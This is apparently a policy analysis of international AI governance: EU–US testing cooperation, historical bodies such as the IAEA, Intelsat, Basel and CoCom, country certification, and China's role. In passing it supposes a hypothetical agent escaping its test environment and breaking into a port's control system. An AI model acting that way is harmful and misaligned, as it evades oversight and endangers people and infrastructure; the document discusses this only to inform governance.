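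Joint tests would let European officials see the evidence as it emerged. The EU already takes part in joint exercises through the institutes' network, and nothing in the Act prevents similar tests of Heron if its maker agrees. For a compulsory evaluation, the Commission may appoint independent experts, but it must consider whether they share ownership, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. These rules don't automatically exclude CAISI or Hassabis's body, but CAISI's agreements with developers and the body's industry funding would make it hard for either to show it is independent. The American side would also have to agree to follow EU confidentiality rules, which could be done through a working arrangement.

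Under mutual recognition, the EU would treat an American pass as proof that Heron met the Act's requirements, and the United States would accept European findings in the same way. The Act doesn't provide for this. Article 39 lets foreign bodies certify high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but the Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models. Full recognition would need an international agreement, usually with the European Parliament's consent, and probably changes to the Act. The United States would also have little to recognize, because the EU issues no certificate before a model's launch.

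| Form | Possible under the Act now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Exchanging incident reports** | Yes for general warnings | A confidentiality arrangement for details; a US reporting duty |
| **Accepting US reports as evidence** | Yes | Enough detail for the Commission to check the result |
| **Joint tests** | Yes, if the developer agrees | A working arrangement for compulsory evaluations |
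| **Mutual recognition** | No | An international agreement, probable changes to the Act, and a binding US system |

Common standards would achieve much of what mutual recognition would, with less diplomacy. Under the Act, a developer that complies with a harmonised standard (one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Those bodies often adopt international standards. If a European standard and the American body used the same test for dangerous biological answers, Heron's maker could run it once and use the result in both places. Each authority would still judge the result and could act against the model.

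### How aviation authorities share the work

Aviation is the best precedent for a lead authority, since Americans and Europeans both build large aircraft and sell them to each other. The United States and the EU signed an aviation safety agreement in 2008, and it took effect in 2011. Under the agreement, the authority where the manufacturer is based does the main certification, so the US regulator, the FAA, certifies Boeing aircraft and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies Airbus aircraft.

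The manufacturer then asks the other authority to validate the certificate. The second authority concentrates on new technology, the most safety-critical features and points where the two sets of rules differ, and accepts the first authority's findings on the rest. It then issues its own certificate. Many simple design changes need little or no further review. Boeing therefore doesn't have to repeat the whole process for EASA, which can still refuse validation.

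This system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified and EASA validated in 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor, and had made it more powerful during development. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and an international review later found that the FAA had not fully understood how MCAS had changed. EASA had relied partly on the FAA's findings, so neither authority caught the weaknesses in Boeing's analysis.

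Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, suspended the model's flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the US regulator, the FAA, did. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve the design changes itself and review the flight controls more widely. Its pilots flew their own tests in September 2020.

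The FAA cleared the aircraft to return on 18 November 2020. EASA followed ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021, with extra conditions. It allowed crews to silence a false stall warning that might distract them and temporarily barred certain high-precision landings. The aviation agreement remained in force, although EASA said it would look more closely at later Boeing designs.

### What this means for an AI lead authority

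Validation had worked well for many aircraft before the 737 MAX, and EASA could not have repeated every American test with its own staff, so the case is not an argument against authorities relying on each other. It does show that a second approval adds little protection if both authorities depend on the same account from the manufacturer. An American AI body could have this problem too. If Heron's maker supplied the harness, explained the safeguards and chose which version to hand over, a European official who read only the body's report would inherit any mistake in that material.

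The AI Office should therefore accept American results on routine questions and repeat the tests that matter most. For Heron, it might accept the record of 200 biological questions in English, repeat a sample in other languages, and run its own test of whether Heron leaves its test environment. It would also need a right to an unscheduled review after a serious incident, as EASA had after the crashes.

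EASA could insist on its own review because it had engineers and pilots, and because Boeing wanted to sell aircraft in Europe. The AI Office has the same commercial leverage but is less prepared to use it. The New Indian Express reports that it employs about 125 people, and Benifei wants it to have more technical staff. Its staff also have to oversee copyright and transparency, which leaves far fewer than 125 people to test models.

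A bigger difference between aircraft and AI models is how quickly they become outdated. Airlines may fly a 737 MAX for more than 20 years, so a European review that takes ten weeks longer is tolerable. Frontier models lose their lead much sooner. If the AI Office waited for the American result and then took ten weeks of its own, Heron might be outdated before Europeans could use it. The AI Office would have to work alongside the American body, with access to the model from the start.

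Regulators also need years to learn how far they can trust each other. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but that part of the agreement did not take effect until November 2017, after inspectors from each side had assessed the other's system. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve. An AI agreement might move faster because there are few developers, but the two sides have not yet agreed on what counts as a good test.

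### The quarrel over European rules

The US government's main complaint is that Europe uses its technology laws against American companies. Trump has made this accusation repeatedly, and in August 2025 he threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American firms. Bloomberg notes that the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. Meta, which refused to sign the code, argued instead that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

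The AI Act's duties apply to companies of any nationality, and the Commission has also questioned Chinese companies. But most frontier labs are American, so American companies bear most of the compliance cost. That cost would rise if an American board and the AI Office required different tests. Heron's maker might need two sets of evaluators and two reports, and the extra work wouldn't necessarily make the model safer.

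The EU holds that companies selling in Europe must follow European law. Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply, according to Bot Mutiny. She also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. The Commission has no authority to cancel a developer's legal duties under Article 55 in return for signing the voluntary Accord. If those duties were cancelled and the developer later withdrew from the Accord, Europeans would have neither protection.

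The Europeans are right about the law, but the Commission has more freedom than this suggests. Under the Act, the Commission "may" evaluate a model, so it can choose not to evaluate Heron if a thorough American report answers its questions. It could promise not to repeat certain tests when the American body shares its full records and gives the AI Office access on the same day. This would reduce the burden that Washington complains about, and the Commission could still reopen the matter after an incident.

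The United States would also have to make concessions. The Accord's audits can remain secret, so the Commission currently has little American evidence to rely on. A US law that made testing compulsory and let the tester share its records with allies would make a closer arrangement possible. Until then, American companies can reduce the duplication by giving the AI Office the same test reports they give the US government, as far as American secrecy rules allow.

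## Why did other countries join earlier US-led bodies, and what made those bodies work?

The European Union can bargain with Washington because it has its own AI law and a large market, but most governments have neither. If the United States offered them a place in an AI body, they would have to work out what they would gain and lose by joining, and whether they could risk refusing. Governments have faced similar choices since 1945 over atomic energy, satellites, strategic exports, bank supervision and money laundering. The United States had a large part in each of the bodies they created, though not all were formally American.

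### Atomic energy: a plan that failed and an agency that didn't

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of its wartime science, had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only an international agreement could prevent a dangerous arms race.

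Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or control the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. Other countries would get help with peaceful nuclear power. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs.

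Baruch also added penalties that no country could veto in the UN Security Council, according to a history of the plan by Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. The Soviet Union proposed that a ban on the bomb come first. The commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed Soviet consent, and the US Department of Energy calls it a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test.

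Better terms might not have saved the plan, because the Soviet Union was already working as fast as it could on a bomb. But the terms gave it little reason to stop. It would have had to give up its secrecy and its veto to join, and within a few years it could replace anything it lost by staying out.

President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953 led to a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The twelve countries that presented its draft statute included the Soviet Union, India and Brazil as well as American allies, according to the IAEA. The statute was approved by 81 nations on 23 October 1956 (IAEA Bulletin, *Milestones in the History of the IAEA*, 2016), and 70 of them signed it three days later (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957). It entered into force on 29 July 1957, after 26 ratifications (World Nuclear News, *IAEA celebrates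 60th anniversary*, 2017).

Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency could get training, equipment and nuclear material. In return, they promised not to use the agency's help for military purposes and accepted checks on the projects it supported. Wider inspections came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material. Inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements.

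The United States had money, technology and a secure seat on the IAEA's board, but it did not control the board. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the outgoing board gives ten seats on the next one to the members most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. Serious violations go to the Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. The Soviet Union could therefore join the agency and keep the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

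The history of nuclear controls also includes warnings. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. That deal was separate from the IAEA, but it showed that nuclear technology offered as a reward for cooperating could help a country build a weapon. In Iraq, IAEA inspectors visited the sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

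### Intelsat: American control with an expiry date

Intelsat, which built and ran the first global network of communications satellites, gave the United States much more formal control than the IAEA did. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a Forethought report by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes its history. After the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into space, the Kennedy administration wanted a quick success and committed itself to a global satellite system in May 1961. In August 1962, Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to build the system with other countries.

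The United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and Intelsat covered every continent by 1969. The US government had left the UN and developing countries out of the first talks because it expected them to want one vote per country and feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays.

Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. They got a return on their capital, free access to the inventions and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies could also win contracts if their bids were competitive on price and quality. Under the interim agreements, members couldn't set up regional systems. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. Compliance was easy to check because COMSAT ran the satellites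 and could see who used them.

Votes depended on each country's expected use. The United States began with 60.1%, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, if members hadn't agreed within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, which equaled the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia.

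Suppose an AI body copied these rules, and the limit on dangerous answers from the hypothetical Heron counted as an important decision. If Washington wanted a limit of two and France alone wanted zero, France would lose. If every European member sided with France, they could block the American limit. But if the limit was one of the decisions with a 60-day rule, the United States could then pass it with the votes of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could delay such a decision, but they could prevent it only by winning over one of those three countries.

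The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them later, when the allies expected better technology to give them a stronger bargaining position. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40%, COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979, and members had a procedure for setting up separate systems. Washington had mainly wanted control over the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and it got the type it wanted, which could serve poor countries with simple ground stations.

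### Bank rules and money laundering: standards without a treaty

The central bank governors of ten leading economies created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt. West German officials had closed Herstatt that June, after it had received German marks from other banks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in New York. The committee first met in February 1975.

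The committee works by consensus, and its standards have no legal force until each member's regulators write them into national rules. Members learn how others supervise banks that operate across borders, and they gain some assurance that their banks' foreign competitors aren't taking greater risks. In exchange, they give up some freedom to favour their own banks with looser rules.

The United States has used New York's importance to foreign banks to influence the Basel Committee, though it has never controlled it. In January 1987 it agreed on common capital rules with Britain, which meant that banks from other countries might have to follow those rules to operate in New York and London. Japan and the other members agreed on a shared standard within the year and published it in 1988. More than 100 countries later adopted it. Enforcement has been weaker against powerful members. In 2014 the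 committee's reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU suffered no penalty.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also started small and without a treaty. The G7 founded it in Paris in July 1989, with 16 members, to stop criminals from laundering money through banks. It published 40 recommendations in April 1990, according to the FATF's twenty-year history. It now has 40 members and reaches other countries through regional groups, according to the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force*.

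Officials from other countries review each member's laws. Under a method introduced in 2013, they also check whether those laws produce 11 defined results in practice, so a country can no longer pass the review with laws it doesn't enforce. Joining can mean rewriting criminal law and giving up banking secrecy, but members get help tracing criminal money abroad and find it easier to do business with foreign banks.

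In June 2000 the FATF also began listing countries with serious weaknesses, starting with 15 countries and territories. Banks move business away from listed countries, and local companies then press their governments to comply, according to an overview from the Swiss university EPFL. By October 2006 the FATF had cleared every country on its original lists. The United States doesn't formally control these decisions, but warnings carry more weight because so many international payments pass through American banks. Large countries also seem to get gentler treatment. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on disclosing who owns companies, but the FATF didn't list it.

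### CoCom: a shared embargo

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, kept militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. The United States began restricting its own exports in 1948, but these controls would achieve little if the Soviet Union could buy the same machines in France. Western governments agreed to form the group in November 1949, and it began work in Paris in January 1950. It operated without a treaty and grew to 17 members.

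The members of CoCom, the Cold War export-control body, agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each government licensed its own exporters. Any member could veto an exception. European companies lost sales, and CoCom itself gave them nothing in return. But their governments wanted American economic aid and military protection, and a 1951 US law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

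CoCom had no inspectors. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union tools for making quieter submarine propellers, with control equipment from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Other governments learned of the sale only after an insider reported it. Congress then banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years.

American influence was large but had limits. The United States insisted on stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union, but Britain abandoned them in 1957 and others followed. The members closed CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each country decide on its own exports, and no member can veto another's sale.

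| | Proposal to operation | Members gained | Members gave up | Compliance check | US control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | Proposed June 1946; never operated | Help with peaceful nuclear power | Secrecy, national control and the veto on penalties | Inspectors and international ownership | US would have kept its bombs until controls worked |
| **IAEA** | December 1953 to July 1957 | Nuclear technology and training | Military use of the agency's help; later, more secrecy | Inspections and material accounts | Secure board seat, no majority |
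| **Intelsat** | May 1961 to April 1965 | Satellite service, returns, inventions | Capital and regional systems | COMSAT could see each member's use | 60.1% of votes at first; at most 40% from 1973 |
| **Basel Committee** | Late 1974 to February 1975 | Information and more equal competition | Freedom to set looser bank rules | National regulators, later reviews by other members | One voice among equals, plus the weight of New York |
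| **FATF** | July 1989 to April 1990 | Help tracing money; a better standing with banks | Banking secrecy and some legal freedom | Reviews by other countries' officials | No formal control; the dollar adds weight |
| **CoCom** | November 1949 to January 1950 | American aid and protection | Sales to the Soviet bloc | National licences, intelligence and informants | A veto, and threats to cut aid |

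### Four conditions, applied to AI

The bodies that worked usually offered something outsiders couldn't easily get, had an affordable way to check compliance, put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage, and gave members a say in decisions. A handful of famous cases can't prove these conditions are necessary, and CoCom lasted 44 years with poor checks. There is some broader evidence for the third condition. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed.

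For AI, the obvious benefit of joining is access to American models. According to it-daily's *Sam Altman Pushes for US-Led Global AI Watchdog*, Altman offers this access and cites the IAEA as one of his examples. But American companies already sell their models in most countries, so access would be a reason to join only if non-members lost it or members were guaranteed to keep it.

Early security warnings would be a safer reward. If Heron found a flaw in hospital software, the body could help members repair it before anyone published the details. Members would get a head start over outsiders, and the body wouldn't have to give anyone a model that could also attack hospitals. India's reactor is a good reason to start with warnings rather than access to the model.

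Checks on AI can require few resources if they examine how governments regulate it. A visiting team can read a country's law, interview its regulator and examine a sample of its decisions, much as the FATF's reviewers do. That would suit a body that sets testing rules, but verifying a pause in training would require far more intrusive checks on chips.

Washington could penalize countries that stay out by restricting their access to chips or the American market. Such restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that too much control over American chip exports would shut US companies out of large foreign markets and probably slow AI development. The FATF avoids part of this problem because private banks, rather than governments, impose much of the penalty. Insurers and large customers could play that role in AI.

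How much a government loses by staying out also depends on the alternatives. The Soviet Union launched a rival to Intelsat in 1971, but it stayed small. A government that refuses to join an American AI body can already download capable Chinese models for free, so losing access to American models is a weaker threat than having no satellite service was in 1964.

Hassabis's plan doesn't mention seats for foreign governments, so it would give them less say than even Intelsat's interim terms did. The United States could keep a large share of the votes and still require some allied support for decisions on test limits and slowdowns. Or it could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest this but also want countries without frontier labs on the board.

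The historical record also suggests that the United States has to give allies something in return for control. It had the most control in Intelsat and considerable power in CoCom, and in both it gave allies technology, economic aid or protection. It gave much less in Basel and the FATF, but it had to persuade the other members. An administration that wants to control an AI body while offering little in return would have no precedent among these cases.

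### Designs that borrow from these bodies

Researchers have been using such cases to design AI institutions since at least 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes four types of institution. A commission would assess the science, as the UN's climate panel does. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. The third type would give more countries access to advanced AI, and the fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety.

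A watchdog belongs to the second type. Ho and colleagues see persuading countries to take part as one of its main difficulties, and suggest rewarding those that do with access through the third type of institution. They acknowledge that this could spread dangerous technology if the best models are useful for both defence and attack. Keeping the types separate helps because a country might want the scientific assessment without the inspections, or the access without either, whereas a single organisation doing all four jobs would have to negotiate everything at once.

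*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) models its proposal on Eisenhower's speech. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries and work together to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement, mainly by controlling chips. This combines the IAEA's reward with CoCom's restrictions. The package makes sense because a country that restricted chips on its own would lose sales, but, as with CoCom, one member's exporter can undo the others' work.

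The Carnegie Endowment has a narrower plan, which covers access to American AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers with different levels of access, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Carnegie argued for revised tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, more action against smuggling, and deals with countries that might otherwise side with China. Tiers let Washington raise or lower the reward gradually. But other countries would have no vote, and a future president could move them to another tier, so tiers would resemble membership only as part of a wider agreement.

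Hadshar and MacAskill use Intelsat to consider how several countries could jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a different task from Hassabis's. AGI here means AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Hadshar and MacAskill call Intelsat a promising model if governments want a joint project, but they don't claim that such a project is desirable. A watchdog would own no AI models, so it couldn't pay its members a return as Intelsat did. But it could still use weighted votes, start with a few allies and operate under an interim agreement with a date for renegotiation.

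In January 2026, MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. His proposed project would have a monopoly on developing AGI and would prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other founders would be a small group of democracies. With a monopoly, members could slow down without a competitor overtaking them, which no standards body can promise. Existing labs would also have to stop competing at the frontier, so the plan is much further from current American policy than anything Hassabis proposes.

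*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty that would build on the existing testing institutes. Models above a threshold of computing power would need audits, and the institutes' network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Today's network can't require a developer to hand over a model, so the treaty would have to give it powers that several of its members lack at home.

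### Certifying a country instead of a company

Trager and colleagues offer the most detailed design for a standards body. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. Its auditors would check whether a government supervises its own developers properly.

In other industries, the US already makes foreign companies' access to its market depend on how their home governments supervise them. The UN's aviation agency audits how well governments supervise air safety, and the US regulator can ban all of a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls short. Since 1991, American law has generally allowed a foreign bank to open a US branch only if its home country supervises the whole bank.

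Suppose the developer of Wren, the small model that finds software flaws, is based in Brazil. The organisation's members first agree on minimum standards. In one version Trager and colleagues sketch, governments must require licences for frontier models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Wren took 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so its developer needs a licence.

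Brazil passes a law with these requirements and sets up a regulator. If Brazil can't afford enough specialists, it can ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, while Brazilian authorities remain responsible for penalties. Before training starts, Wren's developer tells the regulator which data, chips and methods it will use. The developer or an outside tester then evaluates the model's risks.

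Next, the organisation's auditors come to Brasília. They check whether the law meets the standard and whether the regulator applies it, but don't test Wren themselves. For example, they might read the regulator's file on Wren and ask what happened when the evaluation found a problem. If they are satisfied, they certify Brazil. Other members then allow imports of Brazilian AI and products that contain it. They may also sell Brazil advanced chips, though an exporting country could keep other conditions on those sales.

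If Brazil's regulator started approving models without reading the evaluations, the auditors would find out at the next review, and Brazil would lose its certificate if it failed to correct the problem. A German company that built Wren into its security software would have to remove it before selling to other members. Brazilian developers with good safety records would lose customers too, which would give them a strong reason to complain to their own government.

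To stop members from ignoring violations, Trager and colleagues add a rule that each country must put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. If France wanted to keep importing Wren, it would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Governments would therefore need political will to avoid punishing a violation, rather than to punish one as they normally do.

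This rule would be hard to apply to the United States. As of early December 2026, it has no general federal testing law, so it would probably fail the first audit. The other members would then have to block American models that their own companies depend on. They would be more likely to weaken the standard or ignore the result, as the FATF's treatment of American company ownership suggests. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of one important market could start a chain of exits. The plan would work only if Congress passed a testing law before Washington asked other countries to accept certification.

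Certification has a clear advantage for American labs, because international auditors wouldn't enter their offices. CAISI or another US agency would handle the confidential material, and the auditors would examine that agency. Trager and colleagues expect that some standards would still depend on secret information. Setting a limit on computing power, for instance, requires knowing how efficient the best training methods have become. They suggest confidential briefings for a few trusted officials, or letting a country recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason. Other governments might reasonably distrust such a recommendation if it favoured American companies.

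### Where the comparisons break down

Unlike a satellite, a frontier model is data that a thief can copy onto a disk, and developers of open-weight models give copies away. Customs officers also can't tell which AI helped to design a machine or write a program. A ban on imports from uncertified countries would therefore be easiest to enforce against openly sold AI services and hardest to enforce against products made with AI.

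The usual reply is to control chips, because two people can't use the same chip at full capacity at once. This helps most with training, which takes far more computing power than running a finished model. But the advantage shrinks over time, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ in four years, which is about as long as the American nuclear monopoly lasted. Chip controls can give defenders a few years to repair vulnerable software, but they can't permanently keep a fixed level of capability from outsiders.

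AI also changes faster than international standards usually do. The Basel Committee took 13 years from its first meeting to publish its first capital standard. The FATF needed only about nine months, but the leading frontier model has typically changed every seven weeks, or five or six times in nine months. Trager and colleagues propose that governments settle the body's structure within six months of a summit and let experts write the standards separately. Ho and colleagues suggest working with faster expert bodies and starting with a small group of countries when a risk is urgent. Intelsat's interim agreements are an encouraging precedent, although even they took two years to negotiate.

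A small group can decide quickly, but countries that had no part in writing the rules may refuse to join later. Intelsat dealt with this by promising new members a role in negotiating the permanent rules. An AI body could make the same promise and let its first rules expire, so that latecomers wouldn't have to accept them indefinitely.

Private companies hold most of the expertise in AI, whereas governments developed much of the early satellite technology and the first nuclear reactors. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that this makes a joint project harder unless governments can hire specialists quickly. COMSAT shows that a private company can carry out a public mandate. But Congress wrote that mandate, and COMSAT needed rockets that the US government controlled, while frontier labs depend much less on the government.

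Banking is the closer comparison, since banks understand their own risks better than regulators do. From 2004 the Basel Committee let large banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Some banks' models gave much lower requirements than others for similar loans, and the committee later limited how far the models could reduce a bank's total requirement. An AI body could use the labs' knowledge when designing tests, as aviation regulators use engineers from industry, but it would still need enough of its own staff to notice when a lab's figures were too favourable.

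AI's military uses may be the hardest difference from Intelsat to overcome. Armed forces kept their secret satellite systems separate from Intelsat, but the same frontier model can both write business software and plan a cyberattack. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest limiting full access to a few founders, perhaps the Five Eyes countries, and giving later members less. This would make it easier for Washington to share sensitive technology, but every EU country would start in the second tier. The Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes chip equipment the United States can't currently replace, would have good reason to refuse second-tier membership and the bargaining power to ask for more.

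## Can it work without China, or with it, and would a UN body do better?

China has more bargaining power than the Netherlands and much less reason to join an American body. OpenAI has at different times included China in its proposed forum and left it out, and Amodei would admit it only once it met his coalition's standards. Whether a US-led body can do without China depends mostly on what the body is meant to do. Americans can test American models without China's agreement. But Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, so a slowdown might not last long if they ignored it.

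### How far behind are Chinese labs?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so this is a reasonable guide to how far Chinese models trail American ones, though it leaves out any better models that Chinese labs keep private. In July, UK AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

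Suppose a hypothetical model, Heron, launches on 1 June and is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. On these estimates, a model that anyone can download would match it four to seven months later, between early October and early January. Hospitals would have until then to repair their software, because Heron's maker can look for hackers among its customers and close their accounts, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy.

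A 30-day review before Heron's launch would use up at most a quarter of a four-month lead, and probably less, since the company can work on its next model while the testers examine this one. If development instead paused for six months and Chinese labs kept up their present pace, they would draw level after four months and be two months ahead by the end.

Chinese labs might not keep up that pace. Following a leader is easier than going first, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese labs of training models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Chinese labs also have fewer advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies building their own chips were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American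 export controls, so he had a reason to stress their success. Nobody has seen how Chinese labs would do without an American leader to follow, and it would be reckless to plan a long pause on the assumption that they would stall.

### What an American market condition can reach

Crane is a hypothetical Chinese model about as capable as Heron. Its maker sells access through an app and its own servers, and also publishes the weights for anyone to download.

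If Hassabis's plan reached its mandatory stage and Crane had not passed the required test, Washington could tell app stores to drop the app, cloud companies to stop offering the model and banks to stop processing payments for it. It could do this because each sale to an American customer depends on a company that has to obey American law. Crane's maker would lose its American income until it agreed to a test.

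Once the maker uploads Crane's weights, a programmer in Ohio can copy them to her own computer for free and use them without anyone's further cooperation, so Washington has no sale to block. It could forbid American organisations to use Crane, and hospitals and banks would probably comply because they have auditors and lawyers. Criminals and users in Jakarta wouldn't, so the rule would work best on the people least likely to misuse the model.

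A US-led body could test Crane once its weights were public. Only the Chinese government can require a test before then, and it already has some of the rules it would need. Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The assessments deal largely with forbidden political content, and the rules cover services inside China, not weights that foreigners download. But Beijing could extend the assessments to include tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, while Washington has no compulsory system to extend.

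### The case for leaving China out

A body without China might not reach agreement faster, though its supporters expect it to. The G7 doesn't include China, yet its members couldn't agree on a small frontier AI group in October because the US government objected.

The United States has had more success with supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which the United States signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All nine partners belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to strengthen technology supply chains. According to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the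 ports, power supplies and computer networks that the industry relies on.

Although the declaration doesn't cover model testing, it shows that Washington can get partners to sign a joint text when it chooses the subject. Six of the ten members of the testing institutes' network, including the United States, signed it, so a US-led testing group could start with them. Canada, France, Kenya and the EU did not sign. Without the EU, the group would lack the only network member that can already fine a developer for refusing access to a model.

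Secrecy is a better argument for leaving China out. A Chinese official with full access to Heron's results would see which jailbreaks worked and which kinds of software Heron could break into. A state could use that knowledge to attack American systems and pass the held-out questions to its own labs. In September Washington wanted even Britain to wait for new models, so it seems very unlikely to share them with Beijing. China would presumably be just as reluctant to let Americans examine its unreleased models.

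A coalition could also limit China's access to advanced chips, as the US already does. This could slow Chinese labs and preserve the members' lead, and the coalition could offer to relax the limits in return for Chinese cooperation on safety. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy, with a licence, is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026).

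So far Washington has used chips only for the first purpose. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that when Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, the two sides kept export controls out of the discussion. That may have made the talks easier, but it also left the United States with little to offer for a bigger concession. An offer of chips may also lose value over time, because Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips.

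### The case for bringing China in

Supporters of Chinese membership point first to the four-month gap. American labs are unlikely to accept a long slowdown if they expect a Chinese lab to overtake them, and their government is even less likely to order it. Inspectors would also need Beijing's permission to verify a slowdown in Chinese data centres.

Accidents are another reason. If an agent built on Heron escaped a test and broke into the control system of a Shanghai port, Chinese officials might see only an attack from American servers. They would need to reach someone in Washington who could explain within hours that no government had ordered it, and an ally can't do that on China's behalf.

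Bessent draws nearly the opposite conclusion from competition with China. He argues that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks. If he is right, any delay to American labs creates a safety risk of its own. This is a serious argument against a long unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against a 30-day test, which might catch an American model that is itself dangerous.

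The harder objection is that China could join and cheat, or use its membership to delay decisions. The Soviet Union joined the IAEA, but the agency didn't inspect its weapons programme. A body with both China and the United States would probably have to be similarly limited, at least at first. It might exchange warnings and methods, but the more power it had to enter laboratories, the less likely either country would be to join. China's membership would make a slowdown possible, but it would still be unlikely because it would require those powers.

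### What China offers instead

Two days after Hassabis published his plan, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) traces the idea to a Chinese proposal of July 2025. WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

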